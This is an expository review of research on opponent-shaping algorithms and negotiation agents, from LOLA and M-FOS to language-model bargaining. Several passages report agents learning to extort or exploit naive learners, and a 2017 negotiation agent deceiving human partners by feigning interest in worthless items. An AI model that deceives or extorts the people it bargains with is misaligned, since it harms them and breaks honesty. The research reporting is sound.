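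The opponent's gradient toward cooperating in the first round is $-1 + 1.8(p - q)$, so raising $p$ makes cooperation more attractive to it, and raising $q$ makes cooperation less attractive. The opponent's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent, so with $\eta = 0.25$ the shaping term is $0.25 \times 2 \times 1.8 = 0.9$ for $p$ and −0.9 for $q$. Adding the agent's own gradient of −0.45 for each gives +0.45 and −1.35, so the agent becomes more likely to reward cooperation and to punish defection. Once $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than 0.56, the opponent's gradient favours cooperation. But if $\eta$ were below 0.125, $p$ would fall as well, so the outcome depends on how quickly the agent assumes the opponent learns.

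In the full game with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues reported tit-for-tat rates of 81% for LOLA agents and 20.8% for naive learners. The LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round. When they had to estimate gradients from sampled play, their tit-for-tat rate was 66.4% and they averaged −1.17 per round. In the Coin Game, where cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone, naive learners picked up coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own.

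LOLA relies on second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from play. Piche and colleagues note that the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules out large language models. A LOLA agent also has to know its opponent's learning rule and parameters. When the Coin Game agents had to infer the parameters from each other's moves, the share of coins they picked up that were their own colour fell to about 60%.

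LOLA also looks only one step ahead and assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. This did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but much more in Chicken, where a player earns 1 by driving straight at an opponent who swerves, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in Chicken, because each drove straight to try to make the other swerve.

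### Shaping a whole training run

Lu and colleagues removed the need for second derivatives and looked much further ahead. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's training as a game in its own right, in which each move is the choice of a policy for a whole episode:

1. The two current policies play an episode of the underlying game.
2. The opponent updates its policy with its own learning algorithm.
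3. M-FOS looks at both policies, or in larger games at a record of the play, and chooses its policy for the next episode.
4. After many episodes (100 in the prisoner's dilemma), M-FOS updates itself to increase its total reward across all of them.

M-FOS doesn't require a model of how the opponent learns, because it can observe the results of that learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm or an evolutionary search can train it. To train two M-FOS agents together, Lu and colleagues started each against naive learners and gradually replaced these with the other M-FOS agent. The pair mostly learned to play tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. In the Coin Game, two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, against 4.25 for two agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

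M-FOS uses one network to play and another to decide how the first should play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi et al., 2023) replaces both with a single recurrent network, which has a running memory. In this method, called SHAPER, the memory carries over between episodes and resets only when the opponent's whole training run ends. The agent can therefore respond to a recent defection and also track how the opponent is changing.

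Khan and colleagues tested SHAPER in a grid-world version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma from Melting Pot, with about 30 times as many states as earlier tests of shaping. SHAPER earned 22.44 per episode and its naive opponent 21.49, while two naive learners earned 5.56 each. M-FOS earned 15.49 and its opponent 23.88 with evolutionary training, but only 7.42 and 7.28 with reinforcement learning. They concluded that only evolutionary training worked over the game's long horizon.

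They also criticized the Coin Game as a test. The Good Shepherd, an earlier method with no memory between episodes, earned more there against naive learners than SHAPER did (5.44 versus 4.63). This suggests that a fairly simple strategy can do well in the Coin Game. Good results there, including LOLA's, are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle longer interactions.

### Using the opponent's action values

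M-FOS and SHAPER have to train against opponents that go through many updates, which takes a lot of computation. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) avoids simulating the opponent's learning. It assumes that the opponent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q^2)$, where $Q^2$ is the return that the opponent, player 2, can expect after that action. An action whose expected return is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. These returns depend on the agent's policy. If the agent defects after the opponent defects, defection becomes less valuable to the opponent and therefore less likely. The agent can estimate this effect from ordinary play, using only first derivatives.

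In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 with each other, close to the 0.35 that two unconditional cooperators get, and −0.05 against an agent that always defects. POLA, a refinement of LOLA from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), scored about the same against the defector, at −0.03. Training LOQA took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for POLA. But in the prisoner's dilemma, once LOQA agents cooperated almost all the time, they had little experience of defection, and further training made them less likely to retaliate.

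### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA until the shaping term became a product of advantages. Their derivation starts with the policy gradient for agent 1, with the opponent's policy now responding to agent 1's parameters:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^1_t\,(g^1_t + g^2_t)\right]$$

$g^1_t$ is the gradient, with respect to $\theta^1$, of the log-probability of agent 1's action $a_t$, and $g^2_t$ is the same gradient for the opponent's action $b_t$. The first term in the bracket is the usual one. For the second, Duque and colleagues assume the opponent's policy is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^2)$, where a larger $\beta$ means the opponent favours its better actions more strongly. If we ignore the factor that makes the probabilities add to 1, the second term becomes $\beta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}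 Q^2(s_t, b_t)$.

The derivation then counts how agent 1's later actions affect $Q^2$. An action helps the opponent to the extent that it gives the opponent a positive advantage. Each of agent 1's advantages is therefore multiplied by each of the opponent's later advantages. Grouping these products by the later time step gives a modified advantage, which replaces $A^1_t$ in an ordinary policy-gradient update:

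$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k\right) A^2_t$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and an action has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 2 for the opponent. It's a small sacrifice that helps the other player a lot. A naive learner would make it less likely. If the agent's only past advantage was +1, one step earlier, the sum in brackets is 0.9 and the modified advantage is

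$$-0.5 + 1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 1.12$$

The update now makes the sacrifice more likely. If the past advantage is −1 instead, the result is $-0.5 - 1.62 = -2.12$, and the update discourages the sacrifice much more strongly than naive training would.

For an action that hurts the opponent, the signs reverse, so the shaping term discourages the action when things have gone well for the agent and encourages it when they have gone badly. The agent therefore learns reciprocity, helping the opponent after good treatment and harming it after bad treatment. But the term doesn't depend on why things went well or badly, so an agent that has had bad luck may learn to withhold cooperation from a partner who did nothing wrong.

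Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA (under a restrictive assumption about its parameters) and LOQA also contain products of this kind. They also proved that the shaping term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its policy alone, so the method doesn't disturb a cooperative equilibrium. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so two agents have to discover reciprocity before they settle there, because the term can't move them away from it afterward.

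The update uses the opponent's advantages, so training requires access to the opponent's rewards or a good estimate of them. Piche and colleagues point out that the finished policy no longer needs this information. Duque and colleagues changed the formula slightly in their implementation, weighting all past advantages equally and dividing by the number of steps, which they found worked better than discounting.

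### From coins to bargaining and apples

In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, it performed about as well as LOQA. The agents cooperated with each other and with an unconditional cooperator, and an agent that always defected couldn't exploit them.

The negotiation game was closer to bargaining. Two players simultaneously ask for a share of each item by naming a number from 0 to 5. If a player values an item at $v$ and asks for $p$ while the other asks for $p'$, it receives

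$$r = \frac{p\,v}{\max(5,\; p + p')}$$

Each item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. A cooperative player asks for 5 of the items it values more and 1 of the rest, while a greedy player asks for 5 of everything. For a pair of items, one favoured by each player, the formula gives these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other is cooperative | Other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 4.33, 4.33 | 2.67, 4.67 |
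| **Greedy** | 4.67, 2.67 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with continuous actions. Selfish PPO agents learned to ask for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other but kept cooperating when the selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents started out greedy in each encounter, gradually became cooperative with each other, and resisted exploitation by an always-greedy player.

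This is encouraging, but Duque and colleagues removed much of what makes bargaining difficult. There were no messages, the players didn't have to agree on a deal, and each could see how much the other valued the items. They made the values public because Advantage Alignment uses the opponent's value function in training and would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over PPO. Training was also unstable, so they used the version of each agent with the best training return instead of the last one.

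Their largest test was Commons Harvest, a seven-player Melting Pot game much like the open form of Harvest. Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit others scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.78 and 1.48 in two scenarios, averaging 1.63. No other method averaged more than 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, following the rules of a contest based on Melting Pot, so a typical run may do worse.

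The weight $\beta$ changed what the agents learned. At $\beta = 0.5$, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At $\beta = 2$, agents moved between bushes and left enough apples for regrowth, which gave the highest group return but let greedy newcomers exploit them. The best test scores came from $\beta = 1$, where agents guarded their own bushes and fired at anyone who approached, a kind of cooperation that relies more on property and force than on sharing.

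For more than two players, Duque and colleagues replace $A^2_t$ with the sum of all the other players' advantages, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the same extension for investment decisions. The sum of the agent's own past advantages is the same for every other player, so the agent can't direct its response at the particular player who helped or harmed it. In Diplomacy, for example, an attack by France would also make the agent less willing to help Germany.

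Standard Diplomacy creates a further problem. Its scores have a fixed total, so if we ignore discounting, the seven advantages add up to zero. The others' combined advantage is then $-A^i_t$, and the formula becomes

$$A^{i*}_t = A^i_t\left(1 - \beta\gamma\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\right)$$

This only rescales the agent's own advantage, and can reverse its sign after a run of good results. It gives the agent no particular reason to help an ally. A version for Diplomacy would probably need a separate record for each other player.

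These tests also have far fewer moves than Diplomacy. If each agent in Commons Harvest has ten actions, as in the larger of the 2018 grid-world games, seven agents have $10^7$ joint actions, while a turn of Diplomacy has at least $10^{21}$. The negotiation game technically has infinitely many, but asking for 4.9 instead of 5 barely changes the result, which makes learning easier. In Diplomacy, changing a single order can decide whether an attack succeeds.

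### Shaping as extortion

An agent that can influence what its opponent learns may exploit that opponent. In 2012, Press and Dyson proved that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has extortion strategies, which make full cooperation the other player's best response while the extortioner takes most of the gain. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that always played the best response to M-FOS's next policy. M-FOS learned a strategy close to extortion and averaged a payoff of −0.71. They believe it was the first learning algorithm to do so.

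Some results against naive learners are even more one-sided. The table gives the average rewards that Foerster, Lu, Khan and their colleagues report. The two Coin Game rows use different scales.

| Game | Shaping agent | Its reward | Naive opponent's reward | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | LOLA | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.99 each |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 each |
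| Coin Game | M-FOS | 44.26 | −24.62 | 4.25 each |
| Coin Game | SHAPER | 4.63 | −3.35 | 0.47 and 0.26 |
| Grid-world prisoner's dilemma | SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 | 5.56 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS played tit-for-tat against a naive learner until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The learner changed its policy too slowly to keep up, and would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees a score of at least −2. M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, although Foerster and colleagues had found that a higher-order version of LOLA gained nothing by trying to exploit ordinary LOLA.

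This exploitation wouldn't show up in joint payoffs alone. M-FOS and its naive opponent together average −2.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, which is better than the −3.96 of two naive learners, even though the opponent is worse off. Tests of shaping methods therefore have to measure each player's payoff separately.

Whether a shaping agent exploits or cooperates seems to depend largely on its training partners. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners when trained against them but learns reciprocity when trained with another M-FOS agent. Two extortioners both do badly if neither gives in, so training together gives them a reason to stop extorting. The game matters too, as SHAPER's nearly equal rewards in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma show. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) found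 both exploitation and cooperation with language models, depending on the game.

Duque and colleagues trained Advantage Alignment agents by self-play against current and earlier versions of themselves, which should favour reciprocity. Results in the Coin Game support this, since the agents cooperated with an unconditional cooperator they could have exploited. But the update's only criterion is whether steering the opponent benefits the agent, so it doesn't rule out extortion. Duque and colleagues didn't report what happens when a shaping agent trains only against naive learners.

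The most extreme exploitation also requires an opponent that keeps learning while it plays the same shaper. In each run of the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS could influence 100 of its opponent's updates. An agent has no such opportunity against a person who plays it in a single game of Diplomacy, though a fixed extortion strategy could still work within that game if the two interact often enough.

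## Learning to bargain over items in words

In the negotiation game Duque and colleagues used, players exchanged no messages and could see what every item was worth to each other. In Deal or No Deal, the values are private and the players have to talk. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues adapted the game from an earlier bargaining task for their paper *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They paid online workers to play it, which gave them 5,808 dialogues to learn from.

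### The game

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private value for each type of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 to each player. Some items have value to both, so the players can't both score 10. They write to each other freely until one signals that they have a deal. Each then separately enters the division it thinks they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the value of its items. If the entries differ or the players walk away, both score 0.

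Suppose the pool has one book, two hats and three balls. Anna values the book at 2, each hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. Ben values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. If Anna takes the book and both hats, she scores 10 and Ben scores 3. If they take one hat each, and Anna gets the book and Ben the balls, both score 6. There are only 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways to divide this pool, so the hard part is reaching one of them through conversation. The human dialogues contain 2,719 different words, and an average message is roughly seven words long. That makes about $10^{24}$ possible seven-word strings, nearly all of them gibberish.

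### Reinforcement learning one word at a time

Lewis and colleagues treated every word as an action. Their training had three parts:

1. A neural network learns to imitate the human dialogues by predicting each word on both sides.
2. One copy of the network then bargains with another copy that stays fixed. If the learning copy scores above its running average, the update makes the words it used more likely, and otherwise less likely. Later words get more of the credit.
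3. After every four of these updates, the learner gets one more imitation update on the human dialogues.

The fixed partner and the extra imitation were meant to keep the messages in normal English. When both copies learned, their language drifted away from anything people would write. Some drift remained even with these precautions, since the trained network was slightly worse at predicting human messages.

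The researchers also tried planning during the conversation. Before each turn, the agent drafted 10 possible messages, simulated five continuations of the dialogue (called rollouts) for each, and sent the message with the best average score. The table gives average scores, with the agent's first. Failed negotiations count as 0.

| Agent | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
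|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both methods outscored its human partners, but it scored no higher with people than plain imitation did (4.6 against 4.7). It came out ahead because its partners scored less, which brought the two sides' combined score down from 10.5 to 8.8. The agent had learned to repeat its demand in slightly different words. This worked on the imitation model, which eventually accepted, but people often preferred to take nothing.

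Lewis and colleagues also reported that their agents had learned to deceive. In one dialogue, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 each. It first asked for everything except the ball, which left it room to "compromise" by giving up four books that were worthless to it. It got both hats and scored 10, while the human scored 6. The agent never made a false statement about its values, so this would be deception without lying. The researchers report numerous cases but give no count, and they didn't measure what the human partners believed. The agent may have learned to open with a large demand and then retreat because this earned high scores in training, without representing its partner's beliefs.

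### Separating strategy from wording

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, reduced the number of actions by letting the learner choose each move but not its wording. A set of rules first translates the partner's message into a short code, such as a proposal with a price of 150. A learned component, the manager, then chooses a code for the reply. A third component finds a human-written sentence that made the same kind of move in a similar context and fills in the details. The manager has fewer than 10 types of move, and in Anna and Ben's game a proposal can take 24 forms, so it chooses among a few dozen actions instead of $10^{24}$ strings. However, it can't learn any tactic that the codes don't express, and a sob story and a plain refusal may get the same code.

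The researchers tested both designs with people in Deal or No Deal and in a new game based on Craigslist adverts, where a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. Reinforcement learning over words degraded the agents' language. In the Craigslist game, three sentences made up at least 81.6% of what each word-level agent wrote. However, He and colleagues had left out the main safeguard against this, the extra imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues used. Agents that chose codes stayed coherent. Among agents trained to maximize their own score in Deal or No Deal, people rated the behaviour of those that chose codes 2.8 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 1.7 for the word-level agents.

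Although their language improved, the agents did not become better partners for people. The code-level agent reached a deal with people in only 38% of Deal or No Deal games, compared with 67% before reinforcement learning. In the Craigslist game, it insisted on its target price and made a deal in 22% of conversations. Its training reward was 1 for a deal at that price and −1 for no deal, so its average reward with people was about −0.56. By the same calculation, the version that only imitated people averaged about −0.11. Reinforcement learning had lowered the agent's reward on its own objective when the partner was human. He et al. attribute this to the simulated partner used in training, which usually agreed after a few turns of insistence, as had also happened for Lewis et al.

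An agent with a hand-written rule did better in Deal or No Deal. It chose its type of move by imitating people, and it estimated its partner's values. When the two disagreed, it gave up the item it valued least relative to how much its partner valued it. It scored 5.2, the same as its human partners, and reached a deal in 72% of games.

### Learning to talk from nothing

Both of these projects began with human language, whereas *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) examined whether agents would develop a language of their own. Two agents took turns proposing how to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. In some versions they saw each other's proposals. In others the proposals were hidden, and the agents could only communicate through cheap talk, by sending strings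 of symbols with no fixed meaning. Selfish agents trained on their own reward, and prosocial agents on the sum of both rewards. The table shows the joint reward as a share of the maximum.

| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents learned to bargain when they could see each other's proposals, and they divided the items fairly evenly. With symbols only, they did no better than with no channel. Each asked for every item, and which agent got them was close to random. To find out what the symbols meant, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the messages how much each agent valued the items. For selfish agents it was right 21% to 25% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. For prosocial agents it was right 81% of the time about the second player's values but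 only 26% about the first's. The second player shared its values, and the first used them to work out the best division.

The main reason is that a selfish agent gains by exaggerating how much it wants everything, so its partner learns to ignore what it says, and the agent then gains nothing by saying anything informative. Prosocial agents have no reason to exaggerate. Cao and colleagues suspect that their agents' lack of memory of earlier games also mattered, since a speaker that will meet the same listener again can lose its credibility.

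Prosocial agents did badly on two of the four tests, though. When Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent in a community that was half prosocial, it took virtually everything it valued from the prosocial agents in the symbols-only game. When agents could see each other's proposals, it took 82% to 88% from anonymous partners and 100% when it could identify them, so identification mainly helped the selfish agent. Prosocial agents also developed private codes. In the one community that used symbols successfully, different pairs used them in largely unrelated ways, even though every pair included the same agent.

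### Self-play with a pretrained language model

A pretrained language model already shares a language with people, which removes the problem of private codes, at least at the start. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal in three versions. If the players' items are worth $X$ and $Y$, the first player's reward is

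$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the game is fully cooperative, with $\lambda = 0$ it is the original semi-competitive game, and with $\lambda = -1$ it is strictly competitive. In each round of training, two copies of the model play 500 games, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the dialogues that scored above average. They repeat this for up to ten rounds. Because the method selects whole conversations, it doesn't distinguish clever messages from poor ones in the same successful game.

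The scores improved greatly, both between copies and with people. Liao and colleagues collected 1,175 dialogues with paid online workers.

| Version | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive (maximum average 7.5) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative (maximum average 15) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Most of this improvement came from finishing more games. At first, only 6.8% of games between copies ended in a valid deal, because the model invented items, contradicted itself or made proposals that didn't match. After ten rounds, the figure was 96.4% in the semi-competitive version. Among games with people that ended in a deal, further training did not improve the score. In about half of all semi-competitive games with people, the players still missed an outcome that would have been better for one and no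 worse for the other. GPT-4 scored 4.3 against itself without any training on the game, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 300 human dialogues raised its score with people to 4.8. Self-play therefore taught a weak model to follow the rules, but there is little sign that it taught the model to bargain.

In the semi-competitive version, the share of inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6%. Liao and colleagues contrast this drop with the deception that Lewis and colleagues saw. But Liao and colleagues' measure counted impossible proposals and broken agreements as well as lies about values. Most of the early cases may have been plain errors, so the drop is weak evidence about deliberate lying.

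Selfish language models used words successfully when Cao's selfish agents couldn't, partly because they had an existing language to use and partly because the rules differed. In Deal or No Deal, both players score 0 if their final entries don't match, so each benefits from truthfully announcing which items it will claim, even if it exaggerates what they are worth to it. Cao's players could make a hidden proposal to take everything, in case the other accepted.

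Self-play failed under strict competition. Any deal that gives one player a positive score gives the other a negative one, and the loser would do better to refuse, so the model had few successful games to imitate. Self-play led the model to an odd convention in which each player submitted the items that the *other* should receive. Two copies of the model could match their entries this way, but in early trials with people about 95% of games ended without a deal.

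### Disagreement about what is fair

Two honest, cooperative agents can still fail to agree when several deals would benefit both and each prefers a different one. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues (2021) argue that in such cases agents can learn to cooperate under different notions of fairness and then fail to cooperate when they meet.

Anna and Ben's game shows how. Suppose that both have revealed their values honestly. One standard of fairness is to maximize the total, which gives Anna both hats, for a total of 13. Another is to equalize the scores, which gives each player one hat, for a total of 12. These are the payoffs, with Anna's first:

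| | Ben follows the total | Ben follows equality |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna follows the total** | 10, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna follows equality** | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

If Anna follows the total and Ben follows equality, both claim the second hat. If they swap rules, neither claims it, and their entries still don't match. Two copies of either agent would do very well together, so testing agents only with copies of themselves would not reveal the problem.

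Talking easily solves the case where nobody claims the hat, but not necessarily the case where both do, because Anna can defend her claim by pointing to the total and Ben can defend his by pointing to equality. The Nash bargaining solution, which here means the highest product of the two scores, favours equality (36 against 30), but this only helps if both accept it as the standard. An agent that gives way whenever its partner appeals to a different standard would nearly always reach a deal, but a selfish partner could name whichever standard suited it. Refusing to give way protects the agent from this but risks leaving it with nothing.

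This matters for the methods in the earlier sections because summed rewards and inequity aversion favour different outcomes. Opponent shaping doesn't remove the problem either. A reciprocating agent answers cooperation with cooperation, but Ben may see Anna's demand for both hats as a defection while she sees it as the efficient offer.

### Adapting to the partner

One response is to learn about the partner during play instead of in advance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, do this with prompts alone and never update the model's parameters. They prove that in their games no single strategy is best against every opponent. In one game, a seller with a production cost of 43 negotiates with a buyer who has a budget of 63, so a deal leaves 20 to divide. The same pair plays repeatedly, and before each message the agent goes through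 four steps:

1. A language model reads the earlier games and learns to play the opponent's part.
2. The agent thinks of five strategies and drafts a message for each.
3. It simulates the rest of the negotiation for each draft, with the first model replying as the opponent.
4. It sends the message with the best simulated result.

This is close to the rollouts of 2017, but the simulated partner now imitates the particular opponent instead of an average person, which addresses the weakness that made the earlier agents so stubborn. Liu and colleagues tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, each in four roles across two games. In 11 of the 12 cases, it improved on direct prompting by more than the other methods did. With Qwen3 as the buyer, the average gain was 10.0, compared with 4.1 when a model rated the five drafts without simulating anything. With Qwen3 as the seller,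 however, the two gains were almost the same, at 18.5 and 18.1. All the opponents were language models, so it is unclear whether the simulations would predict a person's patience any better than the older ones did.

The method also has nothing built in to limit its demands. It looks for the best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour, and the best reply to an opponent who always gives in is to demand more. In a second game, where both players could gain by trading resources, the combined result was highest when both used the method. This is encouraging, but the players had much more common interest in this game than they would when haggling over a price.

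The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested how well agents adapt to a wider range of situations. Entrants designed agents around language models rather than training the models, and the organisers put the agents into unfamiliar mixed-motive scenarios, including negotiations and collective-action problems. The agents had particular trouble when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

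### Binding commitments without words

Learning can be hard even without private values or unreliable messages. The games in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) have neither. Every player knows what the others want, and players offer each other sets of actions instead of sentences. Once two players accept an offer, neither can take back the commitments in it. The larger games have 10 players with five possible commitments each, which makes $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible combinations. Players receive their rewards only at the end, and some goals give no reward until every required commitment is in place.

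The researchers trained agents with PPO and with a second method that explores without rewards before it plans. They compared the players' total payoff with what the players would have got by acting alone.

| Method | Change from not negotiating |
|---|---|
| Accept what pays off immediately (no training) | +7.6 |
| Exploration, then planning | −44.7 |
| PPO | −46.0 |

The trained agents would have been better off not negotiating. The uncertainty is large, with a standard error of about 26 for both. The comparison also favours the simple rule, which had access to the full payoffs, while the trained agents saw only games and their final rewards. Benac and colleagues trained them only on games with strongly opposed interests and a balance of good and bad outcomes, which were among the hardest. Still, the result separates two problems. Binding commitments stop a partner from going back on its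 word, but an agent still has to judge what a partial agreement will be worth many deals later, and it can learn very little about that from a single reward at the end.

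## Opponent shaping in language models that exchange messages

In the bargaining experiments so far, training did not teach agents how their behaviour would change what their partners learned. Piche and colleagues added this by using Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that had worked in games about collecting coins and apples, to train language models in games where players exchange messages. Their experiments are probably the most direct test yet of whether a method from small dilemmas still works when agents communicate in language.

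### Three games in text

The researchers wrote three two-player games as text. In each, the same pair plays ten rounds. The first is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Language models have probably read a lot about this game, so the prompt never names it and calls the two moves A and B.

The second, Split No-Comm, is a version of the negotiation game that Duque and colleagues used. Two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without exchanging messages, and each can see what the items are worth to the other. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player. The whole pool is worth the same to both players, but they value at least one type differently, so they always have opposite preferences about exactly two types and agree about the third.

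Suppose hats are worth 10 to the first player and 1 to the second, books are worth 1 to the first and 10 to the second, and balls are worth 1 to both. If each player takes the type it values more and they share the balls, both score 105, compared with 60 if both ask for everything.

The game uses the same split rule as Duque and colleagues. Each player names the number of items it wants, and if the claims add up to more than the number available, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. With ten items, players who both claim ten get five each. If they claim six and two, each gets what it asked for and two items are left over. In Deal or No Deal, players who disagreed scored nothing, but here every round produces a payoff to learn from.

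The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and messages. The players divide ten coins in each round:

1. Each player receives a different hand (rock, paper or scissors) and sees only its own.
2. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1.
3. Each player sends one message. The player who goes first changes every round.
4. Both claim a number of coins at the same time, and the split rule divides them.
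5. Both players see the hands and the claims before the next round.

A player with scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so it can't tell who should get the coins until it hears from the other. If one player has scissors and the other has paper, these are the payoffs, with the scissors player's first:

| | Paper claims 0 | Paper claims 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scissors claims 10** | 100, 0 | 50, 5 |

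The players' combined payoff is 100 if the player with the better hand takes all ten coins, but 55 if both players claim all ten. Each player can expect to have the better hand half the time, so two players who always leave the coins to the better hand average 50 each per round, while two who always claim everything average 27.5 each.

A player has a strong incentive to cooperate once its partner reciprocates. Claiming everything with the weaker hand gains the player 5. If the partner responds by claiming everything in the next round, the player loses 50 if it then has the better hand, or 25 on average. Cooperation is worthwhile if the player values the next round at least a fifth as much as the current one.

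### Naive training makes the models greedy

For naive training, Piche and colleagues used a multi-agent version of GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares each attempt with others in the same group. They tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had each model play both sides. Every family ended up with the payoffs of greedy play in all three games. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models scored higher for a while before dropping to those payoffs, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and became greedy without ever doing better.

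In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for all of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands truthfully and then both claimed all the coins. Telling the truth did not reduce their payoffs, because under the split rule a larger claim never brings fewer coins, whatever the partner holds or claims. The selfish agents that Cao and colleagues trained had sent symbols that carried almost no information about their values, whereas these models exchanged accurate information but did not use it.

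Piche and colleagues describe this as a loss of the cooperative tendencies that language models pick up from human text. There is some doubt about how strong these tendencies were. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the greedy payoff of 1, but random moves would average 2.25. A model's first moves can also depend on arbitrary details of the prompt. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that a small Gemma model had a 60% probability of cooperating in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma when the moves were labelled H and K, but 12% when they were labelled I and X. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. That doesn't rule out cooperation in repeated games, where defection has consequences. Still, naive training removed whatever tendency to cooperate the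 models had at the start.

### Fitting Advantage Alignment to a language model

The Advantage Alignment update needs both players' advantages in every round. Researchers often estimate advantages with a second network that predicts future returns, but these networks tend to be unreliable with language models. The alternative is to replay the game many times from each position, but the number of games would grow exponentially over ten rounds.

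Piche and colleagues instead run groups of games with the same random seed, so that every game in a group has the same sequence of hands or item values. An agent's advantage in a round is its discounted return from that round onward, minus the average return from the same round in the other games in the group. If an agent's returns from round four onward are 3, 2, 2 and 1 in a group of four games, its advantage in the first game is $3 - 5/3$, or about 1.33.

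This removes the effect of the random draw, but it is only an approximation. The games have already diverged by round four, so a low return may come from a quarrel in round two and have little to do with the action in round four. The method also gives every word in a turn the same credit, so it can't separate a good argument from the filler around it. Its credit assignment is still finer than in the self-play experiments of Liao and colleagues, which kept or discarded whole conversations.

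The second adaptation is a buffer of past agents. In half the games, the current agent plays an earlier version of itself, which varies the opponents and makes training less likely to get stuck in mutual defection. Storing many complete language models would take a lot of space, so the researchers train only LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters that are each about 0.1% the size of the model. They use the same adapter for both sides. In the two splitting games, a small penalty for departing from the original model helps keep the agents' language intact.

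These changes make the method practical. A training run in Trust-and-Split took about 48 hours on one H100 GPU, the same as naive training.

The agents didn't learn to cooperate in three runs with the buffer but without the shaping term. If the weight on the shaping term, $\beta$, was too small, the agents became greedy, as they did in naive training. If it was too large, the shaping term could outweigh the rest of the objective. The term is a product of two players' advantages, which is positive when both are negative, so an agent could increase it by doing badly itself.

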